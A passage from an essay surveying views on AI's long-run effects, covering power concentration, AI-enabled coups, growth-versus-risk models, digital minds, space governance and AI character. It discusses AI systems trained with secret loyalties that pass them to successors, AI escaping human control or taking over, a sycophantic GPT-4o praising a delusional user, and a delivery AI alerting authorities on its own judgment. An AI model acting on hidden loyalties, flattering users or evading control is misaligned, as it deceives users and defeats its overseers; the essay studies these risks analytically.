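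Heirs may also break up a fortune by spending it. The patient owner in the example gains on everyone else by a factor of about four over 30 years, so if one heir in each generation spends three quarters of the fortune, that cancels nearly all the gain. Trammell and Patel agree that such heirs have limited family fortunes in the past, but they think families would become more careful once nobody can earn a living by working, because an heir who spent the fortune could never recover it. Families could put more of their wealth into trusts that limit spending, and AI managers might be easier to bind to such limits than human ones. Mowshowitz adds that if medicine stops people from ageing, the original owner may never have heirs.

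### Citizens who no longer work or fight

People with no wealth still have some power as long as others need their cooperation. As Kulveit and colleagues argued, a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. Such a state would also be harder to obstruct. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order or tell a journalist about it, but machines in their jobs might do none of these things.

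Trammell and Patel discuss an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that industrialisation helped democracy spread by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If democracy depended on workers having that power, it might not survive once they lost it.

But people already keep political rights without working or fighting. Democracies pay pensioners and count their votes, which is evidence that institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is weaker evidence that this protection would last if nobody's labour were needed and machines enforced people's rights, because pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old, and human officials enforce their rights.

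Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens could keep some power because they could still cause damage. New technology might even give more people that ability, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. They hope a society could deliberately give everyone enough leverage to demand a say but not enough to cause a global catastrophe, and they compare this to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit replied that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to reduce or confine the population that posed it. His reply is convincing about threats of violence. It doesn't settle whether constitutions, courts and voting could keep power shared, though these also rely on somebody to enforce them.

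### Coups with the help of AI

Even a dictator depends on other people. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government must win over soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn others. If AI could do their jobs, a few people might seize power without their cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in 2025, and Davidson discussed it at length with Wiblin (2025) in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*.

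In the interview, Davidson distinguishes three main ways to seize power. In a military coup, someone turns the existing armed forces against the government, which could take far fewer people if those forces were largely automated. A private group could also build its own AI-controlled armed forces. Finally, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts, agencies and other institutions that limit their power, and might never have to use force if they did this gradually.

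Secret loyalties would make any of these harder to notice. A developer could train an AI system to seem to serve its users or the law while it served one person. If AI systems did the research that produced their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without any human researcher knowing. The danger grows if AI improves so quickly that one group gets far ahead, or if outsiders know little about what the leading developers have built.

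Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If a military AI system similarly refused to help overthrow a government, it would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But a system that can refuse improper orders might also refuse proper ones, and whoever controls its training may be able to remove the refusals.

No small group has yet seized a country with AI in any of these ways, so the argument relies on evidence from ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will do. Past coups show that some people will try to take power illegally if they think they can succeed. It is still uncertain whether AI would give them enough of an advantage over governments, rivals and citizens who also have AI.

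### One country outgrowing the rest

A single country could dominate the world without a coup or a war. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asks whether the leader in AI could do so through economic growth alone. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. A country that gained such a lead by growing would not need to attack anyone or break any international rule.

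A head start gives a country a constant proportional lead if growth is steady, but a widening one if growth accelerates. If one of two identical countries starts growing a year before the other, and output doubles every eight years, the leader is always about 9% larger. If instead the first doubling takes eight years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader's economy is twice as large as its rival's after fifteen years, and about three times as large six months later. Shortly before the end of year 16 it is a hundred times as large, so it produces about 99% of the two countries' combined output.

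In this invented example, the leader's output would become infinite after 16 years, which is impossible. Physical limits, or shortages of something that takes time to build, must stop the acceleration before then. If they stopped it after 15 years, the leader would have only twice its rival's output, and that gap might later close. The outcome therefore depends on how long acceleration lasts as well as on whether it occurs.

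Davidson thinks the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. In the summary for Forethought's newsletter, he adds that this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it. Trade and copying the leader's technology could help other countries keep up, while access to resources in space could help the leader pull further ahead. His analysis on Forethought's website deliberately focuses on economics and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. They would have good reason to consider force if they saw that they were about to become insignificant, and the possibility that they would use it is probably the biggest obstacle to a peaceful rise.

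The same process could defeat the worldwide capital tax. Governments can pressure small tax havens today because they have few workers and therefore small economies. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated world, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and become too strong to punish. The effect on ordinary people would depend on who governs that country. Hundreds of millions of people could have a say in the world's future if its citizens still controlled their government, but if a small group had taken over the government first, that group might control everything.

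### Whether this matters more than AI takeover

The best argument for ranking power concentration above AI takeover is that solving the alignment problem would not prevent power concentration and could make it easier, because a dictator needs obedient machines and alignment research may provide them. The motive is also less in doubt, since many humans have wanted to rule and some have killed large numbers of people to do it. An AI takeover requires machines to acquire goals that lead them to seek control, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of such goals.

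The two dangers may also be closer in size than they first appear. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover that leaves the future worthless. If no takeover happens, suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group permanently seizes power, and that its rule halves the value of the future. The expected loss is then 10% of the future's value from AI takeover and 9% (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) from the seizure of power. Removing all risk of AI takeover would raise the second figure to 10%, because a small group could then seize power in the futures that AI would otherwise have taken over.

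With these numbers, someone could reasonably choose to work on preventing coups, especially if that is the more neglected problem. Governments also have long experience dividing command of an army among several people and requiring a legislature's consent for important decisions. They could apply similar rules to AI before anyone becomes powerful enough to ignore them. But the probabilities are invented, and so is the assumption that rule by a small group would halve the value of the future. If such rule reduced that value by only a tenth, the expected loss from a seizure of power would fall from 0.09 to 0.018, less than a fifth of the expected loss from AI takeover.

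One objection is that the distribution of power among people matters only as long as people have power. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asks why people would still own most capital in a world where AI does everything better than they do, including investing. If AI systems can own property, the patient owner in the worked example could be a machine. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom he quotes, thinks such AI would more realistically escape human control than keep obeying today's property laws. In the essay on capital, Christiano similarly worried that the arrival of human-level AI might first shift much of the world's influence to machines with alien values and then make the new distribution very hard to change.

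The strength of this reply depends on how likely humans are to keep control. If the chance of an AI takeover were 90% instead of 10%, the expected loss from a human seizure of power in the first version of the example would fall to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the expected loss from AI takeover would rise to 0.90. Someone who thinks nobody can control such machines should therefore care much less about which humans own them.

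A struggle for power among humans could, however, cause the loss of control to AI. Someone attempting a coup would have to rely on AI systems with little human supervision, because many of the people able to supervise them would oppose the coup. If those systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an opportunity to take power themselves. A successful coup might instead reduce the danger, if the new rulers ended a race between developers and took more care. If they cut the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 10%, but their rule reduced the value of a future without a takeover by a tenth, the expected value of the future would rise from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

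Some precautions reduce both dangers. Outside inspectors who can find a secret loyalty to a chief executive in an AI system may also find a goal that no human intended. Merging all the leading AI projects into one, by contrast, might end a race that makes developers careless, but it would leave a single group in control of the most powerful machines in the world.

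## The view that faster growth matters most

If people in richer societies live better, and human-level AI makes the world much richer much sooner, faster growth might do more good than any other consequence of AI. This argument is simpler than the argument that machines with their own goals, or a small group of rulers, could send the future in a different direction.

### The case for growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should put growth first, growing as fast as they can sustain while respecting human rights. He thinks the welfare of future people matters about as much as that of people alive today. He defines wealth more broadly than official statistics do, including leisure and a healthy environment.

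Much of the argument's force comes from compounding. McCloskey (2009), in *Bourgeois Dignity and Liberty*, estimated that Britain's real income per head had risen by a factor of about 16 since the 18th century. If that took 230 years, income grew by about 1.2% a year. At 0.7% a year, it would have risen only fivefold. Hardly anyone would notice a difference of half a percentage point in a single year, but over the whole period it would have left Britain's income per head more than two thirds lower than it is now.

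The gains went beyond income. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky says that over the last two centuries people have become healthier, less poor and less violent, and have done more to prevent discrimination. He doesn't claim the same for animals. He suggests that most people would like to be generous and fair if it didn't mean giving up other things they want, and that wealth and technology reduce how much they have to give up. If he is right, growth leads people to treat each other better as well as making them richer.

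New technology made most of this possible, and Cowen has worried that it is arriving too slowly. According to Jon Baskin's introduction to an interview with him, Cowen argued in 2011 that the United States was stuck on a technological plateau. Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, later proposed a discipline called progress studies to explain what causes growth. Anyone who shares their concern has an obvious reason to welcome machines that can do research. Delay also means more deaths, since tens of millions of people die every year and better medicine could save many of them.

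### The same future, sooner

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) accepted the case for growth over the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, and even thought most people underestimate how much progress improves lives. He argued that progress and welfare have risen together entirely because better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them invent more. But in his view, this gives no reason to expect faster progress now to benefit people a million years from now, because growth will have stopped long before then.

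Growth has to stop because matter and energy are limited. Christiano cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson to make this point, and a simpler one shows the same thing. At 2% a year, output would grow about 10^86-fold in 10,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Suppose output can grow to at most a million times its present level. A world growing at 2% a year gets there in about 698 years, and one growing at 3% in about 467. At that point the faster world is nearly a hundred times as rich as the slower one, but the slower world catches up 231 years later, and the two are equally rich from then on. Compounding makes the early lead look permanent only because people usually stop the calculation before growth stops. If both worlds last a million years, the faster one gains at most the equivalent of 231 years at maximum output, or about 0.02% of the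 total.

Karnofsky uses the same idea as a test. He starts from the claim that AI will only speed up science and technology, so that people get the future they would have had anyway, "just sooner". He doesn't believe this, but he thinks anyone who wants to prepare for AI should look for ways in which it is false. Faster growth by itself isn't one of them, because it would only bring the same future sooner.

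In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. Stars are burning energy that people could use, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while an existential catastrophe wastes nearly all of it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than the loss from delay.

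The arithmetic behind Bostrom's comparison is short:

longest acceptable delay = reduction in risk × length of the future

If the future lasts a billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. This assumes that every year of the settled future is equally valuable, that the end date is fixed and that the delay changes nothing else. The result depends most on the length of the future. If humanity could expect only another 1,000 years, the same reduction would be worth a delay of ten years, and speed could rival safety in importance.

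Bostrom also recognised that the comparison changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist. A 50-year delay would mean that most of these people die before they could benefit from advanced medicine, so speed matters a great deal for them. Those who put growth first can reasonably take this position, but it is not a claim about the long-run future.

### Growth and the total risk of catastrophe

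A better defence of growth is that it changes the chance of catastrophe. Even a small change would be worth far more than getting the benefits of growth sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events such as asteroid impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. If advanced technology could remove that danger, getting it a year earlier would save up to 1/870,000 of the future. In a future of a billion years, that is equivalent to about 1,150 years, while getting the benefits of growth a year sooner is worth only one.

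Human technology is much more dangerous than asteroids, but Christiano thought faster progress would make little difference to the risk it poses. He believed that almost all the risk of permanent disaster came from technology that didn't exist yet, so faster progress would bring the problems forward almost as much as the solutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some dangerous technology already exists. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could destroy civilisation in any given year, delaying progress is also dangerous.

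They call the chance of catastrophe per year the hazard rate, and add it up over all future time to get cumulative risk, X. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

S = e^(−X)

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years adds 0.1 to X, and the chance of surviving those years is about 90%. If the rate stayed at 0.1% forever, X would be infinite and humanity would have no chance of lasting forever, though it would have about an even chance of lasting 693 years. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

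Now suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If people pass through the dangerous range in 50 years instead of 100, they add 0.05 to X instead of 0.1, and their chance of getting through rises to about 95%. Stopping would be the worst choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

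This doesn't explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. In their main model,

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the most that people could consume with their technology, and x is the share of it they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying to detect pandemics early or by banning a dangerous production method. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If A doubles, a society can therefore halve its hazard rate by keeping its consumption the same and putting all the extra capacity into safety.

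Poor societies in the model choose not to spend on safety, because they badly need the consumption. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they eventually start spending on it. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year and let it start to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's method, that increase is worth about 7 million years of a billion-year future, while arriving ten years earlier is worth only ten years.

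This is the strongest argument for growth as a long-run priority, but it doesn't show that growth matters more than targeted work on safety. Gaining those 0.7 points requires the whole world's technology to advance by a decade. A programme that reduced one particular danger by the same amount would be just as valuable and probably much easier.

The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. They use 1.5, which they call a central estimate from the economic literature. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never sacrifice enough for safety.

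This makes the model hard to combine with the argument from compounding. When γ is above 1, growth can help humanity survive, but welfare can't keep compounding. Welfare can grow without limit if γ is 1 or less, but a catastrophe is then certain to end it.

### When faster growth fails to reduce risk

In this model, growth has to bring lasting progress to reduce risk. A short boom adds risk if it exposes people to more dangerous technology while the hazard is still rising and then returns them to their old path. In the model without safety spending, the argument holds however high the risk peaks, as long as the hazard eventually falls fast enough, because people gain more from getting past a higher peak quickly. A reader in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* had suggested that the argument would fail if the peak were high enough.

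Faster growth can't prevent a catastrophe if the hazard never falls fast enough. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner accepted that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research soon becomes much less productive. Faster growth could then make the catastrophe happen sooner.

Progress must also be reasonably balanced. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, perhaps because treaties take as long to negotiate as they always did, while dangerous technology speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate after t years is

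(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The left-hand factor represents technology, which advances faster when k is larger, and the other factor represents safety measures. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If k rises to 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a model. He thought changing which kinds of intellectual progress come first was about ten times more important than speeding up all of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than any change in the overall speed of progress.

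Inventing a technology may also be more dangerous than living with it. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger carries the same risk today as next year. The player can lower the total risk by stopping, but not by playing faster or slower. To cover other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed for a given set of inventions, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The total risk stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2, as it might be if experiments are more dangerous when many take place at once.

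Good policy can offset some of this. One programme that checks wastewater for new diseases can protect people from many biological experiments, so it becomes better value as the number of experiments grows. Safety equipment doesn't become better value in this way, because every laboratory needs its own.

Much of the risk from human-level AI seems to fall in this category. Whether the first very capable machines have the goals their makers intended depends on how people build them, not on how long people live with earlier technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also models growth alongside the risk of extinction from AI. It finds that a rational person would devote substantial resources to reducing that risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

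Finally, real governments may not respond to wealth the way the model requires. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, one participant objected that fear of losing a war can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection seems historically right to me, because the United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer while building up their nuclear arsenals.

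According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to a 2020 version of the model, which was that it made consumption the source of existential risk, although the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model answers this objection by having better technology raise the risk directly. It still assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety sensibly, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

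In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treats the paper as a general argument against slowing down. But a passage it quotes from the paper supports a weaker claim: if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be limited, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. That rate could still be much lower than the one human-level AI would bring.

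### Less time to decide

Very fast growth could also change the future by leaving people too little time to make important decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 taking place in ten years. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in 1929. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

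MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people mostly wouldn't. If people's thoughts and conversations had sped up as well, the same history would have happened faster. They compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

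Faster growth can reduce risk by shortening a dangerous period, but it can also increase risk by rushing critical decisions. In an invented example, a dangerous period lasts 50 years, with a 0.1% chance of accidental catastrophe each year, and leaders must make 40 critical decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake. The total risk is about 8.6%. If the same period takes five years, the risk from accidents falls to about 0.5%. But if haste makes each decision five times as likely to go wrong, the total risk rises to about 18.6%. If haste only doubles the chance of a mistake, the total is about 8.2%, slightly lower than in the slower case.

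Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for human-level AI. Machines could help leaders understand a problem and compare their options in minutes, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a limit. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They recommend preparing for the hardest decisions in advance, which would help at any speed.

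Another response is to slow down. Karnofsky suggests this might help if society can't adapt to very rapid change, but he notes that each company and government has a reason to keep ahead of the others, so slowing down would probably require an agreement or regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

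Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures give a rough idea of how much risk a delay would add. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, stopping all technological progress for one year adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. A one-year pause would therefore make survival more likely if people used the time to cut the risk from AI by more than that. Slowing only AI would add less risk if other work on safety continued, but more if AI would soon have made the world much safer. If only the most careful developers slowed down, the others could catch up, and the pause might add risk without giving anyone more time to decide.

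## The view that several consequences matter about equally

Some writers think the goals of machines matter most for the long-run future, while others put the distribution of power or the pace of growth first. Still others doubt that any one consequence matters most, because human-level AI could change the future in several separate ways.

In 2022 Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed research on the long-term effects of AI and sorted these effects into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, collective reasoning, and the values that steer the future. They looked for effects that would change the risk of global catastrophe or extinction, lock in some feature of the world, or otherwise change the world's long-term trajectory. In every area they found ways AI could help and ways it could do harm. For instance, it could help governments find agreements that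 suit everyone, or it could speed up military decisions so much that a war starts by accident. They concluded that any one of several pathways could be enough for AI to have long-term effects, and that AI might not have to reach the human level first.

This claim is weaker than saying that the pathways matter equally. Fire and flood can each destroy a house, but someone who lives on a hill should still spend more on smoke alarms than on sandbags. Clarke and Whittlestone did not try to compare how likely the effects are, how long they would last and how much they would matter while they lasted, which would be necessary to show that no consequence dominates.

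### MacAskill's list

MacAskill came closer to a programme in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he studies the transition to advanced AI. He assumed that humanity survives and asked what would make its future better. Some of his proposals would keep options open, such as preventing dictatorship, delaying the settlement of space and slowing AI down. Others would steer events by improving the governance of whoever builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the values and legal rights of AI systems, the rules for space and the way people vote. He also proposed using AI to help people reason and putting responsible people in charge, two aims that bear on all the others. He had not vetted these ideas deeply and expected many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

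Part of his case for a long list comes from a simple model, in which the value of the future is a product:

value of the future = success on challenge 1 × success on challenge 2 × …

A society that distributed power fairly and settled the galaxy peacefully could still be terrible if it mistreated most of the minds in it. Suppose there are four such challenges, each with an independent 50% chance of going well, and the future is worth 1 if all four go well and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5^4, or about 0.06. Raising the chance of success on any one challenge to 60% increases that value by a fifth, so all four matter equally.

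The challenges matter equally in this example only because I gave them equal chances of going well. If one had a 10% chance and the other three had 80% each, adding ten percentage points to the first would double the expected value, while adding them to any of the others would raise it by only an eighth. So the product model still produces a ranking, in which the challenge least likely to go well matters most. If the values of different outcomes add up instead of multiplying, a single very large one can dominate the total.

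MacAskill points out that the model also has an awkward implication. If one person makes all four decisions, with a 40% chance of getting them all right and a 60% chance of getting them all wrong, the expected value is 0.4. That is more than six times the expected value of four independent decisions, even though this person is less likely to get each one right. Anyone worried about power concentration will see this as a reason to distrust the model. MacAskill also warns that people who look for a responsible ruler may choose badly, or choose themselves.

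By March 2026 he had come closer to a ranking. He and Moorhouse described eight projects in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, roughly in order of how excited they were about them. An organisation to evaluate the character of AI systems came first, followed by work to make AI better at philosophy and long-range strategy. Tools for collective reasoning came fifth and an institute for space governance seventh. No project was devoted to the rights of digital minds. The list ranks projects rather than consequences, and a project can rank high because someone could start it right away. Some of their colleagues disagreed with both the choice of projects and their order.

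### Digital minds

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. Software can be copied in minutes, while a child takes nearly two decades to grow up, and digital minds could live in many places where people would die. If a million of them existed and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber eight billion humans after about 13 years. Rules about how to treat them would then affect nearly everyone's welfare. In a 2021 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed how people could share the world with such minds.

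It is hard to say what good rules for digital minds would be. People could own them as they own software today, which would be appalling if those minds can suffer. If digital minds instead owned themselves, earned wages and voted, they would soon win every election. MacAskill says he has no good answer, and he wants people to start discussing economic and political rights for digital minds as well as protection from suffering.

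He thinks early choices could last because governments might have AI systems enforce the first laws indefinitely, and because owners who grow rich from digital labour would resist any change. Unlike people who lacked rights in the past, AI systems might never demand them, since companies that sell AI labour have an incentive to train them not to.

How people design digital minds could matter as much as the law. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a danger from competition. Human workers need a minimum of food, rest and health to stay productive, which limits how bad a competitive economy can make their lives. Digital minds might have no such minimum. If they could edit their own preferences to become more productive, those that gave up friendship, play and rest could displace those that kept them.

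One doubt is whether digital minds will have experiences at all. If they don't, nothing anyone does to them can make their lives better or worse. But a more damaging doubt for a claim about the long run is whether early decisions about how to treat them will last. Countries that once allowed slavery abolished it, though slave owners had grown rich and fought to keep it. A society that gives digital minds no rights in 2035 could still grant them in 2135, when it would probably know more about which of them can suffer. Even MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit less likely for digital minds than for space.

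The reverse mistake may be harder to correct, because AI systems that had the vote and formed a majority would be unlikely to give it up. MacAskill notes that granting AI systems too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control. So there is a good case for deciding on protection from suffering before political power, since people could withdraw the protection if it proved unnecessary.

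### Resources in space

The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and it is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy. In *Space governance*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives this scale as the reason that what people eventually do in space matters so much. If nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, the rules for claiming them may determine most of what ever happens.

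In his Forethought essay, MacAskill fears that the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to reach a resource keeps it permanently. The Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of space it forbids, and American policy is permissive. Governments could instead divide resources equally among everyone alive and set some aside for later generations, leave some star systems untouched, or forbid owners from creating beings that suffer terribly.

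A free-for-all could also destroy much of what people were competing for. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, claimants might use up resources sending more probes, at speeds closer to that of light, just to arrive before their rivals. The winners might be groups that want only to acquire and consume. Nobody knows how large the waste would be, since it depends on whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy.

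MacAskill's suggestions are modest by comparison. He suggests that a new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance because officials regard the subject as remote. He and Moorhouse later suggested a ban on interstellar travel that would last until people know how to govern across such distances, or until a fixed date such as 2100.

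Countries might stop obeying such a clause once it worked against their interests. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suspects that the contest will be over before then, because the economy can grow so much on Earth that one country could get decisively ahead without leaving it. The figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* make this plausible. Humanity produces energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched all of that sunlight. A country that came to dominate the Earth during that growth could rewrite or ignore the treaty. The post's author replied that space might still add advantages, for example if the first country to get there could shut others out.

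I think this objection is serious, and it is consistent with space ranking low in the 2026 list. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less confident about space than about their other ideas, because it may become relevant only late in the transition. The remaining argument for working on space is that it is neglected. They report that the space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small institute could be heard. If a treaty has even a small chance of binding the eventual winner, the stakes could justify paying a few people to work on it.

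### The character of AI systems

A country that gives much of its work to AI will depend on how its AI systems behave in situations their instructions don't cover. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) use "character" to mean the stable dispositions that guide an AI system's ethically significant choices. Both a system that rigidly follows rules and one that weighs each case have a character in this sense.

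Proponents of this view illustrate the stakes with two decisions that people made. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile attack. Protocol required him to report it, and a report would very likely have set off a full retaliation, but he correctly judged the warning a false alarm. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup against the government collapsed. If AI systems do such jobs, what they do in a similar moment will depend on their training.

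An AI system that manages deliveries might notice that someone is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers. It will deliver the parcels if its developer trained it only to do its job, but it may alert the authorities if it was trained to act as a good citizen. Most cases will be far less dramatic, such as a voter asking an AI how to choose between candidates. But if 100 million people ask and the answer leads one in a thousand to vote differently, 100,000 votes change.

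The main reason to doubt this is that developers may have little choice. Customers want systems that do as they ask, armies want systems that fight, and a company that insists on a scrupulous AI could lose to one that doesn't. Users can also ignore a system's advice, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, or retrain the system so that it no longer refuses. Clarke and Whittlestone give a historical example of competition overriding values. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms and kept a society dominated by samurai for more than 200 years, but readopted the weapons when Western powers threatened to colonise the country.

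MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition greatly narrows the choice, but reply that leading AI systems already differ in character and still find customers, and that behaviour in rare events such as a constitutional crisis has little effect on commercial success. Habit could matter too. People who have only used AI that refuses to help with cruelty may be horrified by AI that agrees, while people used to obedient tools may resent any refusal. Companies would then build what their customers had come to expect. The Japanese case gives this reply some support, since the choice lasted over two centuries before competition reversed it, though that is still very short compared with the long-run future.

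MacAskill and Davidson place most of the expected effect of AI character before superintelligence. They think character would shape the long run mainly by affecting other outcomes, such as whether a coup succeeds. They also think each generation of AI may help train the next, so that today's choices influence superintelligence itself, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

People also disagree about whether AI should have moral aims at all. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said there is a great argument that an AI with no view of how the world should be is safest, because it has no reason to seek power. Any sign of a private goal would also be an obvious warning, whereas developers who have given a system moral aims may struggle to tell whether it is misaligned or only acting on those aims. He wasn't sure the argument works. Language models learn from text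 written by people with goals, so a model without any might pick one up unpredictably. Researchers have also found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express murderous and pro-Nazi views, apparently because different kinds of bad behaviour go together in its training data. Training a model to obey any order might similarly give it the personality of someone who would obey any order. MacAskill thinks experiments should settle this question.

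### Collective reasoning

AI could also change how well people find out what is true and decide what to do. Clarke and Whittlestone were more worried than hopeful about this. Groups could use AI to tailor messages to each listener, and people who rarely saw the same information could split into communities that no longer understood or trusted one another. Even people who were never deceived might stop believing reliable sources, as many did with health advice during the COVID-19 pandemic.

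An AI system can mislead people without anyone intending it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it would praise the insight of someone who believed the FBI was speaking to him through his television. Developers can remove failures as obvious as this one. He worried more that a system might quietly confirm each user's political opinions, which would be harder to notice and enjoyable for many people.

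MacAskill is optimistic on balance about AI's effect on reasoning. He guesses that society will rely on AI advice too little rather than too much, because governments are slow to adopt new tools and people distrust them. He and Moorhouse propose projects meant to change incentives as well as inform individual users. One is a public record of what pundits and politicians have claimed, predicted and promised, scored against what happened. If public figures expected their statements to be checked automatically, they would have less reason to mislead people.

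Good reasoning has lasting effects only through the decisions it improves. Clarke and Whittlestone recognise that progress can "wash out": if Thomas Edison had not invented his light bulb, somebody else would probably have done so soon afterwards. Likewise, a forecasting tool that appears in 2027 instead of 2029 will matter in the long run only if it improves an irreversible decision that someone makes in 2028.

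This timing problem is the weak point in the case for reasoning tools, and it also explains MacAskill and Moorhouse's urgency. They think that getting AI capable of good strategic and philosophical thinking even three to six months earlier could be a huge gain, and they would spend far more than $100 million on running it. That is reasonable only if important decisions will be concentrated in a few months or years.

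### A long list or a failure to rank

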